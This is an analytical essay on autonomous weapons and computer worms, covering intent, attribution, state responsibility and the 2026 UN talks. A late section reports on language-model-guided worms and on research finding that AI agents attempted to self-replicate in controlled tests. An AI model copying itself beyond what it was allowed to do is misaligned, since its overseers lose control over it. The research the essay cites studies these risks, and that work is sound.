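AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policies, describes the directive as requiring that humans be able to intervene if a weapon begins to act in unintended ways. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those that nobody supervises after launch, so this can't mean that someone must be able to stop every weapon in flight. A drone with no radio link, like the Molniya, could not receive further input from an operator, so it would need to break off its attack by itself when something went wrong. In principle, an American version that could do this reliably might satisfy the directive.

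The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior approval, and a working group to advise on them, but no major new limits.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive again within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or whether the new text keeps the rule that a weapon must stop or ask its operators when it can't do what they intended.

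## Where does the comparison between worms and autonomous weapons fail?

As an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. With a worm or an autonomous weapon, people choose a rule in advance, and a machine applies it to targets they have not seen.
2. Either machine can therefore cause harm that its operators wanted, accepted, risked or missed, and the damage alone doesn't show which.
3. Investigators of worms answered part of that question from the code, the pattern of victims, the containment features and records of the people involved.
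4. A strike by an autonomous weapon leaves similar evidence, which means much the same.
5. So the methods that worked for worms, and the mistakes investigators made with them, are a guide to autonomous weapons.

The comparison is weakest when it assumes that a drone strike leaves evidence similar to a worm's. A drone doesn't copy itself, it usually destroys itself, and it may follow a rule that nobody can read. Some of these differences make authorship or intent easier to establish than for a worm, and others make it much harder.

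### A drone does not multiply

The legal scholar Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, quotes Scharre's observation that drones "cannot self-replicate", whereas malware spreads from host to host like a virus. An army that launches six drones with one warhead each can cause at most six explosions, and fuel limits where they happen. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour for half an hour. Everything it could hit is within 50 kilometres of the launch point, an area of

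π × 50² ≈ 7,900 square kilometres

Robert Morris could not have drawn such a circle for his worm.

The circle makes intent easier to judge. Operators can look up the hospitals and schools inside it before launch, so they can hardly claim afterwards that they couldn't have known what was there. Less can also change during a half-hour flight than during the weeks that Stuxnet's payload waited.

The drone's limited range also helps identify the attacker, because somebody must have launched it within 50 kilometres of the wreck. But this only narrows down the launch site, which says less about who was responsible if attackers bring the launcher closer to the target, as Ukraine did in June 2025 when it attacked Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries.

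Repeated launches provide more evidence of intent. The people who release a worm may make only that one decision, and they can't reverse it. An army decides each day whether to send more drones. If a software fault causes a drone to burn a school bus, that may be bad luck. But if the army finds out and sends fifty more drones with the same software the next day, it is at least reckless about the risk of burning another bus.

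Although drones don't multiply, every drone of the same type can have the same software flaw. Vignard points out that such a flaw might go unnoticed for longer in autonomous weapons because their operators are further removed from them. Using different software in different weapons would limit the damage from any one flaw, but would make it harder for the weapons to work together.

### One wreck instead of thousands of samples

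Symantec and Kaspersky each had thousands of Stuxnet samples, so they could check each other's conclusions. A drone that explodes leaves at best one damaged copy of its software, and whoever controls the site decides who may examine it.

Outsiders will therefore find it much harder to establish intent, because the target profile may have burned with the drone's memory. Armies also have a good reason to build drones that erase their software when they lose contact, since such a drone is less dangerous if an enemy captures it. But erasing the software also destroys the best evidence of what the drone was set to attack.

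Investigators can often establish who was behind an autonomous weapon more easily than who was behind a worm. The weapon's wreckage includes an engine, a warhead and parts with serial numbers, and faking all of these would be much harder than copying a hidden header from one program into another. This evidence can still mislead investigators, because an enemy can launch a captured drone or take control of somebody else's. Vignard asks how operators who have lost contact with a weapon would know that nobody had compromised it. If somebody had, investigators would still trace the serial numbers to the army that bought it.

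The operators of a drone can know much more about what it did than a worm's developers can know about what the worm did. An army can keep the exact files it loaded onto each drone, including the target profile and the search area. Investigators with access to those files could learn more about one strike than NotPetya's developers probably ever knew about how their worm reached Heritage Valley in Pennsylvania, though without that access they might learn almost nothing.

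### Harm that is quick and permanent

A worm outbreak lasts long enough for the people who released it to react, and their reactions are evidence of what they intended. Morris tried to send out a warning, and WannaCry's operators apparently unlocked some victims' files. A drone's final dive takes seconds, so its operators have no time to react in a similar way.

Permanent damage is also weaker evidence of intent than it was with NotPetya. An explosive warhead does permanent damage whether its operators meant to hit a tank or a bus, so the damage is about equally likely under either intention. Speed and permanence both make intent harder to establish, but they have little effect on how hard it is to identify who launched the attack.

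The severity of the possible harm affects how harshly to judge a known risk. A one-in-a-hundred chance of forcing an uninvolved office to reinstall its computers might be worth taking, but the same chance of killing a family needs a much better justification. Ignorance about bystanders that would be careless in a team releasing a worm could therefore be reckless in a team launching a drone.

### War and peacetime

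A worm found in peacetime could have come from almost any country, or from a student. In a war, there may be only two armies with drones in the area, each with familiar models, so it is often easy to tell which army a drone belongs to.

Intent is harder to establish in wartime. In peacetime, nobody has a lawful reason to blow up a lorry in a foreign town, so investigators can assume that whoever launched the attack was hostile. An army at war may lawfully attack a fuel truck and may sometimes lawfully accept civilian harm nearby. If its drone destroys a dairy's milk tanker, the strike could be a deliberate crime, lawful collateral damage or a mistake, and both sides have an interest in how outsiders describe it. An unclaimed drone attack in peacetime is more like a worm because there are many suspects, unlike in war.

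Vignard's comparison for the UN's disarmament research institute also finds overlap and important differences between cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Both increasingly depend on learning software, and private companies develop most of the technology for them. Inspectors can't count copies of a program as they can missiles, and they can't easily tell whether a program has a military purpose. Vignard nevertheless argues against merging the UN's two sets of talks, because cyber operations, unlike physical weapons, raise doubts about what "territory" and "armed attack" mean in the UN Charter. That is a good reason to keep the legal negotiations separate, but investigators in one field can still learn from the other.

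### Rules that nobody can read

Stuxnet's target check was a written rule, so anyone who understood the code could work out which controllers would pass it, including ones the worm had never reached.

A weapon that recognises objects in camera images usually relies on a neural network, a program containing a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on labelled pictures, and an algorithm changes the weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The finished network gives each new image a score for every label. The weapon's software can then apply a rule such as

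attack if the score for "fuel truck" is at least 0.9

Investigators who recover this software intact can read the label, the threshold and the list of labels that count as targets, but they can't tell why a particular milk tanker scored 0.93. The score comes from an enormous number of small calculations that don't correspond to obvious features such as wheels or a tank. Vignard describes the process as too complex to trace back, and Crootof warns that a weapon's reasons may be "as inscrutable as the action was unexpected". Researchers have since learned to trace some of what happens inside neural networks, but what they find is much less definite than Stuxnet's requirement of at least 33 frequency converters.

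The labels are still good evidence of what people meant to attack, but weaker evidence of what the weapon would attack, because a label is only a word that somebody attached to a set of pictures. If the pictures labelled "fuel trucks" included milk tankers, the network would have learned to pick out both. The training pictures would show this, but they don't have to be stored on the drone.

### Errors that depend on the scene

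Crootof describes how the Soviet army trained dogs in the Second World War to carry explosives under German tanks. The trainers used Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol. On the battlefield, the dogs followed the familiar smell to Soviet tanks. A network trained mainly on pictures of army trucks in mud could likewise learn to respond to the mud.

Average error rates can hide such problems. Suppose a network mistakes civilian lorries for fuel trucks 0.2% of the time in clear daylight and 16% of the time in low sun, and 95% of the test pictures show clear daylight. Then

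average error = 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16% = 0.99%

The developer can honestly report an overall error rate of about 1%, while a commander who launches at sunset faces one sixteen times as high. A commander who has seen the separate figure for sunset and launches anyway is reckless. If the developer never passed that figure on, the developer may deserve most of the blame. Stuxnet's check, by contrast, gave the same answer for the same equipment at any time of day.

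Investigators can't read why the network selected a target, but testing can partly make up for this. With a working copy of the network, they can test it on thousands of pictures of the site in different light and count how often it selects the milk tanker. Vignard wrote in 2017 that there was no way to verify that such a system would perform as requested. That is right if verifying means guaranteeing its performance in every possible scene, but tests can still measure how often the network fails in particular conditions.

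The tests have to use the same version of the software that will be used in the field. Crootof notes that some weapons might keep learning in the field, so the weapon that strikes could differ significantly from the one that military lawyers approved. Crootof suggests short deployments, regular checks and resets, or a ban on learning in the field, at least for choosing and attacking targets.

An enemy could also cause the error deliberately. Vignard gives the example of a stop sign with changes too small for a person to notice, which make a self-driving car's network mistake it for a different sign. If somebody altered the milk tanker in this way, they would share responsibility for the strike, but the weapon's software would contain no record of who they were. Learned recognition can therefore make it harder to establish who caused a strike, as well as whether it was intended.

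### Overreach and misidentification

Most of the unwanted harm from worms was *overreach*, in which a rule works as written but applies to too many machines. NotPetya attacked any Windows computer it could get into, including a hospital's. An autonomous weapon can overreach too, if its target profile covers every tanker lorry. But it can also *misidentify* an object, picking one that its profile was never supposed to cover.

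To judge overreach, investigators compare the rule with what the people who wrote it knew, such as how many foreign companies used the Ukrainian tax program, and the malware cases are a good guide to this. To judge a misidentification, investigators need to know how often the weapon's neural network made such mistakes and whether the operators had seen the error rates. The malware cases offer little help with that, because the malware used exact checks, which seldom confuse one thing with another.

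The number of wrong strikes also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a valley contains 5 fuel trucks and 500 civilian lorries, and a network recognises 90% of the trucks but mistakes 1% of the lorries for them:

fuel trucks selected = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

civilian lorries selected = 500 × 0.01 = 5

More than half of the vehicles the network selects would be civilian. On a military road with 100 fuel trucks and 10 lorries, the same network would select about 900 trucks for every lorry. Operators can calculate this from the network's error rates and a rough idea of the traffic, without understanding how the network works. If they had that information, they can't blame the software's obscurity for the result.

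Misidentification also gives dishonest operators an excuse. An army that wanted to destroy the dairy's tanker could blame the low sun, and nobody without the software could disprove it. The excuse is useful because, as Crootof explains, international criminal law generally requires intention or recklessness. If a weapon destroys a hospital and its user neither intended this nor acted recklessly, the user has committed no war crime.

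### Crootof's case against comparisons

Crootof tests four common or possible comparisons for autonomous weapons and rejects all of them as a basis for law:

| Comparison | Why it fails, according to Crootof |
|---|---|
| Weapon | Understates the machine's ability to act independently |
| Combatant | Nobody knows how to train a machine in the laws of war, or can deter it with punishment |
| Child soldier | The law bans child soldiers mainly to protect children |
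| Animal | The closest match, but there is almost no law on animals in war to borrow |

The choice of comparison can also decide the legal result. A weapon is lawful if people can use it lawfully, whereas a combatant must be able to tell soldiers from civilians. The same machine can therefore be lawful if it is treated as a weapon and unlawful if it is treated as a combatant. Crootof observes that supporters and opponents of a ban both switch between the two comparisons when it helps their case.

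Comparisons can also limit what people imagine. People who call an autonomous vehicle a "driverless car" tend to picture an ordinary car without a driver, though it need not have a steering wheel or a private owner. Similarly, people who picture an autonomous weapon as a single robot may overlook a network of sensors and drones in which no part counts as an autonomous weapon on its own.

Crootof includes malware among the forms an autonomous weapon could take but does not test whether the worm is a good model for the other forms. Comparing autonomous weapons to worms avoids a common fault of such analogies, which is to make people picture a robot soldier. But it also suggests that the weapons spread without limit and follow exact rules, and neither is true of a drone with a camera. Officials who took the comparison too literally might demand copy limits and kill switches when they should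 ask how the weapon performs in low sun.

### A defence of the narrower comparison

The best defence of the comparison relies on Crootof's concession that the right one can change with the question. A self-driving lorry can count as a vehicle under a speed limit and as a driver when a court decides who is liable for a collision. Likewise, a drone can resemble a worm for one purpose, working out what people meant when they left the choice of target to a machine. An investigator still needs separate evidence of who launched the weapon, what they were aiming at and whether they accepted harm to anything else. The investigator can also still make the mistake of inferring the aim from the list of victims.

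Part of the same lesson could be drawn from landmines, without any computer code, but few mine explosions have left evidence that rival experts in several countries could all examine. In the worm cases, those experts' first conclusions, such as the early doubts that Lazarus had written WannaCry, can also be checked against years of later disclosures. The cases are much more useful as a record of how investigators make mistakes than as a model of how drones behave.

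### Worms guided by AI models

Several of these differences disappear when an AI model directs the worm, because the worm still copies itself, but a learned system now makes its choices in ways people can't interpret.

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues demonstrated a prototype worm that used a freely downloadable language model to work out how to attack each machine it found (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Owners can stop an ordinary worm by patching the flaw it uses, but this one could look for another weakness. On an isolated test network, it reached half the machines in about five days.

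The prototype spread far more slowly than Slammer, which needed only minutes, because it needed hundreds of model responses for each target. It used only publicly known flaws and common security mistakes. Such worms are unlikely to stay limited to known flaws, since stronger models already find new ones. The researchers gave the prototype no way to hide and tested it on a network without internal barriers, which they call a worst case. They have not released the code.

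In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights could already complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, although Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if their past rate of improvement continued.

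Anthropic's researchers think an AI worm spreading across smart gadgets would take days to double in number, but would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. If it doubled every three days without slowing, it would grow from one device to two million in about 21 doublings, or nine weeks. Two million is roughly the peak size of Kimwolf, the network of hijacked devices on which the researchers modelled their estimate. They called the estimate rough because it relied on one past network and one type of gadget, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

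AI-guided worms would make authorship harder to establish. Stuxnet's sophistication suggested that a government had paid for it, but sophistication will no longer suggest this once a free model can do the skilled work. Investigators first connected WannaCry to Lazarus by comparing its code with the group's earlier malware, and they would have less to compare if a model wrote new attack code for each machine.

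The harm could also be large. In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group of experts estimated the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed the capability was widely available.

### What does intent mean when the code chooses?

David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) that earlier worms could only follow certain instructions from their designer, but a worm with an AI model "can learn".

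Suppose the developers of the invented worm, which stopped the pumps at a naval fuel depot and a city waterworks, replace its target check with an instruction to an AI model to keep fuel from reaching the fleet. The worm gets into the waterworks, where the model determines that the depot must close if its fire hydrants run dry, so it cuts off the city's water. The model correctly identified the waterworks and chose to attack it as a means to the goal that people had set, so the harm came from neither misidentification nor overreach by a written rule.

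The authors never thought of the waterworks, so they did not intend that harm in the ordinary sense. Even if the model intended it in some sense, this would not show what its operators wanted, just as a soldier's decision to loot doesn't show that the general wanted looting. Crootof wrote in 2018 that AI was not yet advanced enough for a weapon to act intentionally or recklessly, and that punishing one would be impossible anyway. The claim about intention is more debatable now that models can make and describe plans.

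It makes more sense to judge the decision to let the model choose targets. If the authors knew from tests that the model almost always attacked civilian utilities when this helped it reach a military goal, they accepted that kind of harm, even if they didn't know which city would lose its water. If they knew only that it might do so and set no limits, they were reckless. Authors who ran no tests are not much less to blame, because people who hand over the choice of targets know they can't predict it.

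It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the harm when judging whether a user was reckless. A description as broad as "something unexpected" would make every user reckless, since anyone can foresee that from a capable model, while one as narrow as an attack on a particular waterworks by a particular route would excuse everybody, since nobody could foresee it. A reasonable description is one that users could have acted on, such as "damage to water supplies", because they could have told the model to leave water supplies alone and tested whether it did.

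The evidence might be better in one respect for a worm controlled by a language model than for a drone's target-recognition system, because each copy of the worm could contain its instructions in plain language. An order to avoid hospitals would show that somebody had thought about hospitals, but not that the model was likely to obey or that the worm's developers believed it would.

An AI agent might also copy itself without anyone telling it to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes this from worms that people release deliberately, and notes that leading AI agents have already attempted it in controlled tests. Such an agent would face more obstacles than a deliberately released worm, but if it succeeded, no person would have released it or chosen its targets. Investigators would have to ask who built the agent, who gave it access to a network, and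 whether those people knew it had tried to copy itself before.

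## How should states treat a strike that may have been unintended?

Suppose a country at war launches a drone at an enemy fuel depot. The drone instead burns a railway fuel depot in a neutral country, killing two workers. The country that launched it blames a navigation fault. The neutral government has to respond within days, long before anyone outside the army that launched the drone can examine its software.

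The state that was hit could hold back unless somebody proves the strike was deliberate. It could respond to the deaths and the fire whatever caused them. Or it could ask whether launching that drone, in that condition and so close to the border, was reckless.

### Proven intent, effects or recklessness

The best reason to wait for proof of intent is that retaliation can't be undone. A government that bombs an airfield in reply to a software fault may start a war that neither side wanted. The International Court of Justice leaned toward requiring such proof in *Oil Platforms*, when it looked for a specific intention to harm American ships. But states seldom get such proof. Nobody has published the orders behind NotPetya, more than nine years after the attack. A state that expects no consequences without proof also has an incentive to let its drones erase their memory and to keep its test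 reports secret.

The effects of a strike are much easier to establish than the intent behind it. The neutral government can count the dead and the burnt tanks by evening. The workers' families have lost just as much if the cause was a software fault. A state that must answer for every wrong strike has a reason to test its software and little reason to lie about its motives. The articles on state responsibility already work roughly this way for obligations that don't require intent.

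However, if states used a strike's effects to decide whether to respond with force, they would treat every malfunction as an attack. A third country could then provoke a war by feeding a drone false satellite signals. Effects also depend on luck. If a drone crossed a border and fell in a field, its operators would have behaved no better than if it had hit something, but nobody would respond.

To judge whether a strike was reckless, investigators examine the decision to launch, which somebody certainly made. They can ask how close to the border the army launched, whether the drone had any way to stop, and whether others of its type had strayed before, all without establishing which depot anyone meant to hit. Britain and the United States both called NotPetya reckless without claiming that Russia had aimed at Maersk.

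Recklessness in the strict sense is hard to prove because somebody must have known of the risk, and the evidence of that is in the same closed files as the evidence of intent. Governments could avoid this problem by agreeing on a fixed standard, such as a ban on launching near a border without a tested boundary check. That would be a test for negligence, though, and states have not agreed on one. A deliberate attacker would also prefer a verdict of recklessness to one of intent.

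The neutral government doesn't have to use one standard for everything. A mistaken demand for money is easy to put right and a mistaken air raid is not, so the evidence it needs should depend on what it plans to do:

| Response | What the neutral government should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Demand an explanation and compensation | The drone belonged to the other state and did the damage |
| Impose sanctions | The launch was reckless, or the other state refuses to explain it |
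| Retaliate with force | The strike was deliberate, and force is necessary to prevent more |

Intent matters less when a state is deciding whether to shoot down the next drone over its own territory, because a drone about to burn a second depot is equally dangerous whether or not its operators intend it to.

### When does it pay to call a strike an accident?

A state that faces a much lighter penalty for accidents has an incentive to describe deliberate strikes as accidents. The numbers in this illustration are invented. A deliberate strike gains the attacker 40. It costs the attacker 100 if others judge it deliberate and 10 if they judge it accidental. If p is the probability that others believe the excuse, then

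expected gain = 40 − 10p − 100(1 − p) = 90p − 60

The attacker's average gain is positive when p, the probability that its excuse works, is greater than two thirds. The attacker gains 7.5 on average if the excuse works three times in four, and loses 15 on average if it works half the time.

Other states could raise the penalty for an accident from 10 to 50. The expected gain from a deliberate strike passed off as an accident is then 50p − 60, which is negative even if everyone believes the excuse. But a state that has a real accident also faces the higher penalty, though it gained nothing from the strike.

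That extra cost does some good by giving honest states a reason to take care. Suppose an army has a 20% chance of an accident each year, and tests costing 3 a year would halve it. If an accident costs 10, the tests save only 1 a year on average, so the army skips them. If it costs 50, they save 5 and are worth doing. The higher cost is hardest to defend when no reasonable test would have prevented the accident.

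A better arrangement would make the penalty depend on cooperation. A state that hands over its records and is found to have had an accident receives a penalty of 10, and a state that refuses receives 50. An attacker that withholds its records then loses at least 10 overall, while one that hands over genuine records risks the full penalty of 100. An honest state receives a penalty of 10, unless its records burned with the drone or contain secrets it can't risk revealing. The arrangement depends on the records being hard to forge.

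The calculation also assumes that a penalty can outweigh the attacker's gain, but destroying an air-defence radar just before an invasion might be worth far more than 100 to the attacker. A government that has believed one claim of navigation failure will probably be slower to believe a third, so the excuse becomes less useful to an attacker who repeats it.

### How people react to accidents and machines

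Little direct evidence supports any value of p, and the best-known war games on uncrewed weapons tested something else. A suitable experiment would describe the same strike to several groups of officials, vary whether a person or a machine chose the target and whether the attacker called the strike an accident, and compare how many in each group wanted to retaliate.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a game in which players managed a future crisis in East Asia, with many autonomous systems on both sides. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended. The game shows how such an incident might start, but a single game without a comparison group can't show how often it would, or whether the other side would accept an explanation.

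In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players who lost a drone to enemy fire responded less aggressively than players who lost a crewed aircraft. This is evidence that people care about who died, but it doesn't show how they would react to a drone that killed their own citizens by mistake.

Past accidents with ordinary weapons offer some guidance. On 9 March 2022 an Indian missile landed near Mian Channu in Pakistan without killing anyone. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan did not retaliate, although it didn't get the joint investigation it demanded. In August India dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures.

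China reacted differently after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three people. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. The United States later paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, but China never accepted the explanation.

India's excuse was easier to believe than the other. India had nothing obvious to gain from firing one unarmed missile at a small Pakistani town, whereas the other strike hit an embassy with several precise bombs. Two cases aren't enough to estimate p, but they suggest that it depends heavily on whether the strike would have made sense as a deliberate one.

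### Who is responsible when nobody chose the target?

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that autonomous weapons create a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does something terrible and nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that the programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing a machine is meaningless.

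This gap is smaller than it first appears. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a market knowing that it will kill shoppers is responsible, as with any other weapon. If a bomb's tail fin snaps and the bomb falls on a house, perhaps no one has committed a crime either, but few people call that a gap in the law. Cases are harder when several people each knew part of the risk. For example, a developer may know that the software fails at sunset, while only the commander knows when the attack will take place.

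*Command responsibility* might apply to some of these cases. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intention or recklessness.

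But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has no guilty mind. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) that the doctrine can still apply to autonomous cyber weapons. Their argument is attractive because a careless commander would otherwise be better off using machines. A commander who should have foreseen a massacre by soldiers may go to prison, but one who never considered that a program could do the same damage might escape punishment.

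The analogy with a subordinate is imperfect, because a commander can train, question and discipline soldiers but may have no way to inspect how a neural network picks its targets. The analogy works best after a first bad strike, when the commander can stop using the weapon and call for an investigation. A commander who does neither has failed in much the same way as one who ignores reports of looting by soldiers.

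Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons require new law. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, told Reuters in March 2026 that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and the United States think existing law is enough.

### Payment without proof of fault

Criminal law can't hold anyone responsible for a strike that nobody intended or recklessly risked, so Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) turns to tort law, under which people pay for harm they cause. Tort law developed partly to deal with industrial accidents, and Crootof proposes a similar regime in which states pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, without victims having to prove fault.

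The neutral country in the invented case could then claim compensation for the depot and the two workers without examining the weapon's code. The state that chose to use the weapon, and presumably benefits from it, would pay for the weapon's errors, which that state is also best able to reduce.

A rich state might treat no-fault compensation as an ordinary expense of war. In the accident illustration, a deliberate attacker who paid 10 in compensation would still gain 30 if there were no other penalty. The scheme therefore helps victims but needs a separate penalty for recklessness or intent. States would also have to accept it, and those that use the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to. If the scheme covered only violations, states would still dispute which deaths were lawful collateral damage, and it would leave out civilians whose deaths the law permits.

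### How could anyone test a claim of accident?

A state that blames a strike on a navigation fault should be able to show where the drone was supposed to go. Several kinds of record would help, each by ruling out different lies.

A preserved log would contain the drone's position, its sensor readings, the software version and any commands from operators. If the recorded position jumps by 40 kilometres in a second, a navigation fault or false satellite signals become much more likely. A smooth course to the neutral depot would make it hard to believe that the strike was unintended. The drone must either transmit the log before impact or store it in a protected recorder, and even a short transmission could reveal the drone's position to the enemy.

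A recorded target profile helps distinguish misidentification from overreach because it shows what the operators told the weapon to attack. Recorded limits on area and time also help. If the drone crossed a boundary in its mission file, something failed, but operators who set no boundary cannot credibly claim that the drone violated one.

All of these are files, and the army that holds them could rewrite them after the strike. Hashing, which the developers of Gauss used to hide their target, offers a partial remedy:

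1. Before launch, the army computes the hash of the mission file and deposits it with a neutral body, together with the drone's serial number. The hash reveals nothing useful about the target.
2. If the drone hits something it shouldn't, the army shows the file to investigators.
3. The investigators hash the file and compare the result with the deposited code. Changing even one coordinate would produce a different code.

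An army could cheat by depositing a harmless file and loading a different one onto the drone, so investigators would also want to check the drone's memory, or at least whether its flight path matches the file. The method also can't show why people chose the settings, because a boundary drawn too wide through carelessness would have the same numbers as one drawn that way on purpose.

A prompt explanation is valuable because the state has to commit to an account before it knows what evidence others hold. But honest states also get their first explanations wrong. India attributed its accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 to a technical malfunction, then punished officers for human error that August. When a state changes its explanation, other governments should ask for the records rather than assume it lied.

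Compensation is weak evidence about intent, because a deliberate attacker can afford it too. Withdrawing every drone of the type involved until the army finds the fault is probably more convincing, because the army needs those drones in the war and a state that was pleased with the strike would be reluctant to give them up.

### Horowitz and Scharre's incidents agreement

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed an agreement on autonomous incidents. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their warships clear of each other, use agreed signals and not stage mock attacks. The two navies also met regularly to review incidents. A modern version would cover autonomous ships and aircraft that operate near another state's forces.

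When two crewed warships come too close, one captain can radio the other, but an autonomous boat may have nobody to answer. If both navies know in advance how such boats behave, a sudden turn is less likely to look like an attack. An agreed channel for reporting malfunctions would also let a state warn others while a faulty drone was still in the air. A warning at that point could save lives and would be more believable than one issued afterwards.

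The 1972 agreement dealt mostly with behaviour that both sides could see. Neither side can see the other's software, and an enemy that knows exactly how a boat will react can exploit that knowledge, for instance by drawing the boat away from something it is guarding. An incidents agreement is therefore most promising between rivals in peacetime. It would help a neutral country next to a war less, unless the parties let other states use the reporting channel.

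### What the Geneva conference decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 states parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want. According to JURIST, the United States, Russia and other states blocked a mandate for a binding treaty at the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, so the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument whose legal form is undecided.

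The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said that existing law covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Support for a treaty has grown. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favoured negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the convention. In November the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, a looser test, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

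Many of the measures that would help with unintended strikes appeared in the expert group's draft of December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025):

| Draft measure | How it bears on an unintended strike |
|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Caps the harm from one fault and gives investigators something to compare with the flight |
| Don't let the system significantly change its mission without a human, including by learning | Keeps the weapon close to the version that people tested |
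| Make the weapon possible to switch off in time, or able to disable or destroy itself | Shortens a failure |
| Keep it inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Reduces the number of civilians it can reach |
| Provide clear controls, instructions and training | Helps crews avoid mistakes like those of the Patriot batteries in 2003 |
| Investigate and report incidents internally | Establishes what happened, at least for the state itself |

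The draft gave "unintended engagements" as a reason for clear controls and training. It also prohibited using a weapon whose effects operators cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, which is close to a rule against reckless release. Under the draft, states "should" take most of the practical measures. They "must" investigate incidents, but only those that may have broken the law of war.

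States then weakened parts of the text. In August 2026 the ICRC urged them to keep a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. On 3 September that paragraph was still in the chair's revised draft, with clarifications for delegations that did not regard the terms as agreed law, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch found that the final report, adopted about a day later, mentions none of the four terms. The report keeps the requirement of human control and judgment.

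The loss of traceability matters most when a state claims that a strike was an accident, because a state that can't reconstruct how its weapon selected a target can't show that the selection was a mistake. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and its delegate warned that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript). The mandate that states agreed in November is somewhat stronger than a deliberative one, since the group now has to produce an instrument, but any party can still block the result.

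The July draft also leaves out the ban the ICRC wanted on target profiles that represent people. Such a ban would have ruled out missions like Ukraine's reported test near Bakhmut, in which the drones were set to attack everything they found. Tighter limits on area and time would not have made that test safer for a wounded soldier inside the area.

Even the December draft would not have required a state to share its findings. On the last day of the expert group's talks, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. A neutral government whose depot had burned would still have to ask the other state for its records and draw its own conclusions if that state refused.
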